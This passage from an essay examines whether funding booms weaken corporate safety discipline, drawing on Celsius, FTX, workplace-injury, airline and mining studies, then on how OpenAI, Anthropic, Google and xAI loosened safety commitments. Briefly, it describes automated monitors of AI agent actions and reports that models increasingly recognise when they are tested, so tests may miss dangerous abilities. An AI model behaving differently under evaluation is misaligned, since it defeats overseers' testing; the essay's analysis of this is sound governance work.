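- It bought shares in funds run by Grayscale, mainly a bitcoin fund whose shares traded for more than the bitcoin behind them. It had to hold new shares for six months, and the premium disappeared. It lost roughly $160 million.
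- It gave ether to a company called StakeHound, and the digital keys to it were lost, at a cost of $105 million.
- It bought the business of KeyFi, a crypto investment firm, over the objection of its own chief financial officer. Celsius put the loss at "tens of millions of dollars or more". KeyFi and its head, Jason Stone, replied that Celsius had authorized the trades.

The three losses with definite figures add up to about $553 million, so roughly $250 million must have come from KeyFi and other failures.

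The risk staff often had no part in these decisions, or showed no better judgment than the people they were supposed to check. Patrick Holert, who handled financial risk at the time, learned of the Equities First loans months afterwards and then gave the firm an "A" rating. The risk committee agreed at its first meeting to raise the Grayscale investment to 30% of the assets Celsius had deployed.

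### Who wanted the controls at Celsius

Holert had offered to write risk policies in 2020, but Celsius co-founder Daniel Leon told him not to. Celsius reconsidered at the end of that year, when it was preparing to register with Britain's financial regulator. Heavy losses then led it to hire experienced risk managers from traditional finance in 2021.

Investors do not seem to have made working controls a condition of funding. In October 2021, the *Financial Times* reported that Celsius had raised $400 million. The company had hired a head of internal audit two months earlier, but he told Shoba Pillay, the examiner in Celsius's bankruptcy, that he "never operated as the head of audits" because executives kept delaying his plans.

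The new risk managers raised objections. In March 2021, when the rival lender BlockFi began to cut its rates, the chief risk officer, Rodney Sunada-Wong, asked whether Celsius was letting its promises to depositors determine how much it had to earn. His colleague in charge of credit replied, "Dead on." Staff repeatedly recommended lower rates, and a senior manager in the treasury department suggested slowing customer growth. Alex Mashinsky, the chief executive, feared that customers would leave and usually overruled his staff. Celsius lowered its bitcoin rate for part of 2021, but the rate was back up to 6.5% by the end of April 2022.

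It is hard to blame competition alone, because BlockFi, a major rival, cut its rates first. That gave Celsius room to pay less, but Mashinsky still chose growth. BlockFi went bankrupt anyway in November 2022, after FTX collapsed.

In January 2022, Celsius's risk team rejected a plan to put $300 million of ether into Anchor, a high-yield savings program on the Terra network, but then gave in. The chief investment officer wrote to Mashinsky, "Mission accomplished." Terra's currency collapsed four months later. Celsius withdrew its money in time to limit its loss to $30 million, partly through luck. Holert said the head of the company's bitcoin-mining business told him not to share information with the risk team.

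The clearest case of erosion came at the very end, in May 2022, when Celsius failed its own test of whether it could meet a wave of withdrawals. Its policy prohibited new investments after a failure, but Celsius relaxed the test instead, much as Lehman had raised its risk limit. But most of the other controls had never been binding. The main standard that slipped was the older, simpler one of lending only against good collateral.

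Celsius also deceived its customers, so competition explains only part of its conduct. It spent at least $558 million buying CEL, partly with customers' deposits. The purchases drove up the price while Mashinsky sold at least $68.7 million of his own holdings. He pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2024. The higher price also made the company look healthy. Celsius valued its reserve of CEL at $6.6 million in early 2019 and $1.5 billion at the end of 2021, although many of its employees came to regard the token as worthless.

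### FTX never had controls to lose

FTX was once the world's second-largest crypto exchange by trading volume. Investors valued it at $32 billion in early 2022, and it went bankrupt that November with about $7 billion missing. Its new chief executive, John Ray, had overseen the bankruptcy of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud in 2001. Chapman (2022) reported in *FTX’s new CEO worked on Enron’s bankruptcy* that Ray had never seen such a "complete failure" of corporate control.

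In April 2023, Ray's team published a report on what had gone wrong. The team had reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed 19 employees, according to BNN Bloomberg. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) describes the findings. A handful of executives around the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the whole group. It had no complete list of its employees, and 56 of its companies produced no financial statements. Another 35 kept their books in QuickBooks, accounting software for small businesses, along with a jumble of spreadsheets and chat messages. Employees submitted expenses in a chat channel, and managers approved them with emoji. Bankman-Fried wrote that staff at Alameda, which he also controlled, sometimes found $50 million they had lost track of, and added "such is life".

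FTX and Alameda punished people who objected. Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's American business, complained about how the group was organized and managed. His bonus shrank drastically, and a company lawyer told him to apologize to Bankman-Fried, but he refused. Alameda fired a lawyer who had expressed concern about its lack of controls and risk management.

These findings give no sign that FTX was ever better run. Ray's team wrote that its practices had put assets at risk "from the outset". finews.asia's *FTX Debtors Release First Report* also says that the former managers showed little interest in setting up oversight. In his 2022 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, Ray described an independent board that took office only after the collapse. Some regulated subsidiaries were better run, but they were a small part of the group.

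FTX's investors did make some checks. Temasek, a Singaporean state investment company that lost $275 million, said afterwards that it had spent about eight months on its review, reading audited accounts that showed a profit and looking into licensing and cybersecurity. But audited accounts for one part of a group reveal little about the rest, and 56 of the group's companies never produced any accounts. Asking for a list of all the companies with their accounts, or for a meeting with the group's independent directors, would probably have exposed the problem. FTX still raised money at a $32 billion valuation, so its investors either did not ask or accepted poor answers.

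Ray's team had reason to portray the old management unfavorably because it was trying to recover money from insiders, but there is little doubt about the main points. Three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted him in November 2023. The fraud makes FTX harder to use as evidence about booms, because the company may have lacked controls to keep the misuse of customers' money hidden, rather than because it grew too quickly to build them.

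### Two companies that failed

Celsius and FTX are famous because they collapsed, so they can't show how often fast-growing companies lack controls or how often it matters. Plenty of successful startups probably had equally messy books and sorted them out later. A fair test would compare all the crypto firms that raised money in 2018, a lean year for crypto prices, with all those that raised it in 2021, looking at their controls when they were the same size. If the 2021 group had weaker controls, that would be good evidence that easy money lets companies skip them.

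If abundant money shifts funding toward riskier companies, a boom could lower an industry's average discipline even if no company relaxed its rules. The venture capital research makes this plausible. A study that followed only established companies would miss the decline.

### Young AI developers

Some AI developers adopted formal safety controls before most of the money arrived. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, when its revenue was still tiny. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised about $12 billion in 2024 before publishing the first draft of its framework in February 2025. Newer developers therefore face a greater risk of never establishing controls, although an early framework may be no more binding than a late one.

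Like FTX's investors, investors in AI developers probably check what could cost them money, and don't always check even that well. A developer that wants to list its shares must have audited accounts, so it will probably develop financial controls eventually. But a financial auditor does not check whether the developer's tests would detect a dangerous ability in a model. Unless a customer, insurer or regulator demands it, a developer can raise billions without showing anyone that its safety controls work.

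The research on investors who spread small sums over many startups hardly applies to frontier AI developers, whose backers make a few enormous investments and can watch each one closely. These backers may still accept founder control or weak oversight to get a stake at all, as investors in FTX did.

AI developers also do not hold customers' deposits. Celsius could hide its losses only until enough customers asked for their coins back, and then the losses became public within weeks. Nothing comparable forces an AI developer to reveal that its safety tests are inadequate. The tests could stay inadequate for years without causing harm, or the problem could come to light only through an accident.

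Growth may be the closest parallel, since an AI developer can outgrow its safety team as some banks outgrew their risk controls. Celsius's assets grew about 37-fold in 16 months, and the specialists it hired during that period spent much of their time fixing what was already in place.

One can tell whether a developer's controls eroded or never formed by looking for the first time its safety staff stopped or delayed something valuable. If they did so in 2023 but no longer can, the developer has lost discipline, and it makes sense to protect the old rules from being relaxed. If they never have, there may be no discipline to protect, and outside investors, customers or regulators would have to insist on working controls before they fund the developer, buy from it or let it operate.

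## How money can also make firms safer

Effective safety controls cost money, no matter who requires them. An AI developer has to pay for researchers to look for dangerous behavior, computers to run their tests, and staff to monitor its models after release. A rich developer can afford all of this, but one that is short of cash may decide to spend less on it. If this is the main effect of money, the boom is making AI developers safer, and safety is more likely to suffer when it ends.

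### Why companies cut safety first

A company in financial trouble can cut safety spending more easily than most other spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off slowly and that its benefits are hard to demonstrate to investors because serious accidents are rare. A company may skip maintenance for years without noticing any effect, whereas its bank will respond to a missed loan payment within days. One of their examples is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

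*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two further reasons why poor companies may be less careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but both reasons are standard economics. First, safety research has large upfront costs, and competitors share many of the benefits. A research program that would strain a developer with $1 billion in sales might barely affect one with $50 billion. Second, a company with few assets cannot pay for a large accident, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it careful, but a boom that makes the company rich gives it more to lose.

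Money can also make testing faster. A developer with enough staff and computers can run many tests at once and may finish in two weeks what used to take eight.

### Injuries at firms short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw tested the idea on injury records that US employers must keep. They matched 25,380 workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 firms that owned them, from 2002 to 2009, and compared each workplace with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Debt that firms took on later had no such relationship with injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

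A badly managed firm might both borrow too much and injure its workers, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar ones that were largely unaffected.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Estimated change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
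| --- | --- | --- |
| A tax holiday in 2004 | Firms with foreign profits could bring them home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers had more to spend on their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

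None of the three experiments is conclusive. In the credit freeze, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends beforehand, and the oil experiment covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. The tax holiday gives the cleanest comparison, but when Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, its result was statistically significant in just one of their two models. Still, the three events affected different firms at different times and their results all point the same way, so it is unlikely that something other than cash produced all three.

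This may not apply to AI developers, for two reasons. First, when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, injuries rose with the firm's debt but had no clear relationship with the cash it held or earned. Second, frontier developers have raised most of their money from shareholders, so the finding about debt applies to them mainly through their computing contracts.

The other reason is that employers pay for much of the harm when workers get hurt. They lose production, pay more for insurance and have to offer higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost to the firm at very roughly $99,000 per injury, so a firm with spare cash has good reason to spend some of it preventing injuries. An AI developer has much less reason to spend its cash preventing harm to people who are neither its customers nor its employees.

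### Profits and airline accidents

Airline accidents are a closer parallel to AI accidents because they are rare, can kill many people at once and mostly hurt people outside the company. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before, adjusting for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes and the difficulty of flying in Alaska.

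A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was significant only at the 10% level, but it was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average. The link therefore can't easily be explained by some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

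The effect was strongest at small airlines, while profits and accidents had no clear relationship at large ones. Rose suggested that large airlines may have had less trouble raising money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. If the first explanation is right, extra money does little for the safety of a company that already has plenty. If the second is right, a company's finances matter less when someone outside it enforces the rules.

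BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen that complicates this. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The risk was greatest near the goal, where a small saving could determine whether the airline met it. Caskey and Ozel (2017) similarly found higher injury rates at listed companies that had only just met investors' earnings forecasts.

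A developer that has just listed its shares may have plenty of cash and still rush a release to meet a quarterly forecast.

### Mining injuries when metal prices rise

Money does not always make companies safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that workers at American metal mines got hurt more often when business was good. They combined the world prices of 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with each mine's quarterly reports of injuries and hours worked.

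Metal prices are useful here because no single mine can affect them. Trouble in Kazakhstan may raise the price of uranium, for example, but it has nothing to do with how carefully a mine in Utah treats its workers. The economists compared each mine with itself a year earlier.

| After a 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal | Change at the mine |
| --- | --- |
| Hours worked | Up 0.33% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | Up 0.15% |
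| Safety violations found in routine inspections | Up 0.13% |
| Violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence | Up 0.05% |

Longer hours do not fully explain the extra injuries, because the injury rate already adjusts for hours worked. New recruits do not fully explain them either, since injuries also rose among workers with more than six months at the mine. Injuries were unrelated to prices in later quarters, as one would expect if prices were causing the injuries.

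In Charles and colleagues' explanation, a mine can prevent accidents by buying better equipment, which takes money, or by training its workers, which takes them away from digging. When the price of its metal rises, the mine can more easily afford equipment, but each hour of training costs it more in lost sales. In their model, the mine buys more equipment and trains its workers less. It also digs more intensively, which is itself dangerous. The total number of accidents could rise or fall, and in the data it rose.

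Two effects matter for AI developers. A company with more money can more easily afford safety work (the cash effect), but a company with more to sell loses more whenever safety work delays a sale (the delay-cost effect).

Charles and colleagues then separated the two effects. If a gold mine's owner also has a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives the owner more cash to spend on the gold mine without raising the value of an hour of lost gold production. The gold mine should therefore show the cash effect without the delay-cost effect. A 1% rise in the prices of metals from an owner's other mines reduced injuries by 0.021%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the owner did not mine had no effect.

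These numbers do not show that the delay-cost effect is seven times as strong, because nobody knows how much of the silver money reached the gold mine, and the 0.15% is a net figure, after the cash effect has offset some of the harm.

A 1% price rise increased the injury rate by 0.074% at mines whose owners had no other mines, but by 0.164% at mines that belonged to a larger group. Charles and colleagues think this is because the larger groups already had other sources of cash, so a high price did little to help them afford safety and mostly made delay more expensive. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, but if it is real, it suggests that extra cash does the least to improve safety at companies with large reserves, like Anthropic.

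All of these effects are modest. A 10% rise in metal prices is associated with about 1.5% more injuries per worker, so mines do not abandon safety whenever business improves. Mines also operate under federal rules and regular inspections, which probably limit how much safety they can trade for production.

The mining results do not contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's, because the cash in their experiments mostly came from taxes, loans or another line of business, and did not make an hour of work at the affected workplace more valuable. An investment boom both supplies cash and makes time seem more valuable. Money from investors is like the silver mine's profits, and on its own it should make a developer safer. But investors invest because they expect enormous sales, and a developer that shares those expectations also thinks it has more to lose by waiting.

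### The price of a 14-day delay

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and has finished a model that will raise its revenue by 10%. Its safety team asks for 14 more days of testing. If the delay only postpones the extra sales, it costs:

$50 billion × 10% × 14/365 ≈ $190 million

If the boom continues until the developer has $500 billion in revenue, and another new model is again worth 10% more, the same 14 days cost $1.9 billion. If the developer spends 1% of its revenue on safety staff, their budget has grown from $500 million to $5 billion. The boom has made both the safety team and the cost of doing what it asks ten times as large.

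The delay costs about 0.4% of revenue both times, so the larger company can afford it just as well. But its managers may find the delay less worthwhile if they compare its cost with the loss that testing could prevent. Suppose the extra testing has a 1% chance of catching a fault that would cost the company $20 billion. The testing is then worth $200 million to the company, which is slightly more than the delay costs at first but only about a tenth of what it costs later. At the larger company, the fault would have to cost over $190 billion to justify the same two weeks.

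Some faults become more expensive as a company grows. If a fault makes a model give customers bad advice, it does ten times as much damage with ten times as many customers. But if a model could help someone attack a power grid, the damage depends on the grid, and the developer may never have to pay for it. The delay-cost effect therefore most weakens the tests that protect people outside the company.

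The $190 million could be too high because it counts revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller if the developer could use the same computers to serve customers with its older models. But it could be too low if customers left for a competitor during the delay. If 2% of them left and stayed away for a year, the developer would lose another $1 billion, so a competitor with a good model can make the delay several times as expensive.

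In the mining model, higher prices lead to more equipment and less training. An AI developer's safety staff and test computers are like equipment, since it can hire or buy more. Time for safety work before a release is like training, because the developer has to give up sales to get it. If AI developers respond to the boom as the mines responded to high prices, they will have larger safety teams with less time to work before each release.

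### What AI developers spend on safety

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check this. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers eight days, July 13–20, too few to show whether the share is rising or falling.

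The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. These three measurements do not include how many people work on safety or how much the company spends on them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains Anthropic's warning that 6% does not represent its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses hardly any computing.

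The same report gives examples of the safety work that money can buy. In August, an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents at Anthropic and blocked about 0.002% of the actions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most urgent ones to human reviewers. Nobody could afford to have people check a billion decisions, so this monitoring is a benefit of having plenty of computers. But how well it works depends on whether the automated systems pick the right 50 transcripts, which these figures don't measure.

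Comparing developers is even harder. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, which is a different measure from a share of one week's research.

Safety research can also gain computing power while its share of the total shrinks. If a developer triples its research computing while the share for safety falls from 10% to 6%, its safety researchers still get 80% more computing than before. The company could truthfully announce record spending on safety even as critics correctly point out that safety's share had fallen.

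Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every developer log all its computing work and publish how it divides the total. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be precise enough to confirm that a company had moved most of its computers away from building stronger models, but probably not to detect a company halving the share it devotes to safety if that share were as small as Anthropic's. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

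A developer can devote more computing power to safety without delaying a release by taking it from customers instead of from the researchers building the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. In the model, taking computing power from customers reduces current sales, while taking it from research delays the next advances. The more valuable the finished technology will be to customers, the more that delay costs, and above a certain value it is cheaper to take all the extra computing power from customers.

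In Gan's main scenario, a developer that does this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. None of the rules he tested that also slowed research beat this by more than one percentage point. The percentages depend on invented inputs, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and some problems may need time more than computers. But if the model is roughly right, a developer that finds delay too expensive could still become a good deal safer by serving fewer customers for a while.

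### What a bust would do to safety

If only the cash effect mattered, a bust would be bad for safety. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies with cash flow problems often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes years to appear. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control over them. A developer that could no longer pay for its computing might likewise have to accept its suppliers' terms, and research into problems that future models might cause would be an obvious cut.

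A bust should also weaken the delay-cost effect, because a company with falling sales loses less by waiting, but only if it has money in reserve. A company that has to pay a supplier by the end of the month may need the new model's revenue to survive, so even a short delay could ruin it. Charles and colleagues think a company might "recklessly speed up production" to pay its creditors. Trout also lists a struggling firm's wish to survive among the things that distort its decisions about safety. Whether a developer would be in this position depends largely on how much computing it has promised to pay for. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that a company could buy so many data centers that it takes on too much debt, and that "some people are trying."

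Others expect a bust to help by slowing AI development as a whole. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued that progress depends on rapid growth in computing and in the number of researchers, which depends on rapid growth in investment. If investment stopped growing, safety researchers would have more time before models became much more capable. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, an essay named after past slumps in AI funding, questions whether development would slow down much. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects the less serious investments to disappear but frontier AI to survive.

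The doubters have a good point about the largest companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still earn more than they spend, so they could keep building when investors stopped paying for everyone else. New competitors might not replace the ones that failed. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that cheap used chips would not help newcomers much, because AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. The fiber-optic cables left over from the dot-com crash, by contrast, lasted for decades. A bust might therefore leave fewer developers and less rivalry between them, but the survivors would be the ones that could best afford to keep going.

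People who want stricter rules for AI also disagree about how a crash would affect the politics. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that journalists and the public would turn against AI executives, who would be short of money and struggle to resist new restrictions. The essay on another AI winter discusses the opposite worry, that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who fell for the hype, and that new rules would seem less urgent.

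The banks' response to 2008 is weak evidence that a crash would make AI developers safer. Banks gave their risk officers more authority after losing money on the loans and securities those officers were supposed to limit. An AI crash would more likely start with disappointing revenue, and investors who lost money that way would learn nothing about whether the models were dangerous.

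## Safety commitments that AI developers weakened between 2023 and 2026

AI developers' own promises are more direct evidence of how a boom affects them than the experience of banks, mines and airlines. Several companies put their promises in writing while the industry was much smaller, so anyone can compare the early versions with the later ones. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened written commitments, OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests, and Google and xAI released major models before publishing safety reports on them. These cases differ greatly in how well they support the explanation critics often give for all of them, that money and competition eroded safety.

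### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. ("Compute" is computing power.)

The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned its remaining members after its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for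 AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The words "to date" also fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and tripled it every year, 5 units a year would fall from 5% of the total to less than 0.2% in the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing power they used. But the announcement called this team the company's main research bet on the problem, which is hard to reconcile with routinely refusing the team's requests.

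Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and said safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge.

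The boom may have contributed to the team's shortage of chips, since chips used for long-term research cannot serve customers or train the next product. But office politics explains the shortage at least as well. Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to argue for the team's share, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and the team lost him after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse at that point, although another said it had existed from the start.

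By August 2024, eight more safety researchers had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Within weeks of dissolving the team, OpenAI had also added a new formal control, a Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

Departures during a boom are weak evidence that safety discipline is eroding, because unhappy staff have so many other places to go. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Sutskever left to found a company that soon raised $1 billion, so their expertise stayed in the industry.

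### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a new model, o3. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing time, so it did not break a written rule. It said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

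That is plausible, and OpenAI also knew more about what to expect from o3 than from GPT-4, because it had recently tested a similar model. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognize when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether o3's shorter tests missed anything.

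The complaint about Google and xAI concerns the timing of their safety reports. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model, a brief one, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

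xAI promised to finish its draft framework of February 2025 within three months, but took until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which followed about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Researchers at rival companies criticized it for not publishing the results. They had a commercial interest in doing so, but they were right that nobody outside could check.

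In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who saw an "emerging pattern" of models being launched well before the promised documents were published.

A late report prevents outsiders from objecting before the release, when an objection might still change something, though the company may still have run the tests. Google seems to have fallen behind on its promise because of time pressure. xAI had hardly established the practice of reporting, so its case is more like that of the crypto firms that never built controls than that of Lehman Brothers.

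### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework within days of the report about shorter tests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out. The 2023 version let OpenAI release a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower. The new version, *Preparedness Framework*, lets OpenAI release a model with "High" capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

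OpenAI's old medium-risk limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the company could already have released a very capable model if it judged the safeguards good enough. The change is therefore smaller than Goldman and Kahn suggested when they presented it as the end of that limit.

The clause about competitors was a bigger change. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, on three conditions:

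- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous model raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the clause among the main changes. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." The critic Gary Marcus took the clause to mean that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governs OpenAI's decisions.

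The conditions are stricter than these criticisms suggest. Two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a single careless newcomer could lower the minimum for both. The clause also protects less as the newcomer's model becomes more dangerous, because OpenAI's own model then adds less to the total risk, which makes the first condition easier to meet.

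OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category that could block a release. It had tested whether a model could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It now said that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through monitoring and rules for users. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher at another organization found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release.

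The timing gives Etzioni some support. In 2024 OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old rules allowed a release. A more persuasive successor might have been rated too high to release. But there is no public evidence that any model was about to exceed the limit, so this could also be a coincidence.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models with some extra training. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

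### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's case matters most because its original promise was the strongest. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to." In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, the company stressed that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules.

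It then revised them several times.

| Version | Main loosening |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full tests instead of three. No fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level. Safeguards could be relaxed if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
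| May 2025 | The security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 | No general commitment to pause |

The table leaves out changes that strengthened commitments. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Some of the loosening also had sensible reasons. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. But Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer, which was a literal margin of safety, with a general requirement to estimate how quickly models would improve.

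The May 2025 change looks most like a rule relaxed just before it would have become a problem. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that few employees could steal such a model anyway.

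In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, recalls that some people had thought the company was aiming for protection against sophisticated employees. He considered that goal unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have been right about the threat, but it would probably have had to delay the model if it had kept the stricter reading.

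### What changed in February 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, the company turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

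Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safety measures are worse than theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests had proved ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND had judged security against the most capable governments "currently not possible." Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. Jared Kaplan,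 its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*).

Anthropic added formal controls to compensate. It now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments." It kept its existing safeguards.

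Critics were as angry about the broken promise as about the new rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to the policy. Karnofsky had already responded to this kind of complaint, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

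In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause but later came to see the decision more favorably. They point out that even the 2023 policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, which Anthropic broadened in 2024, and they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise nobody will follow. But they warn that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse.

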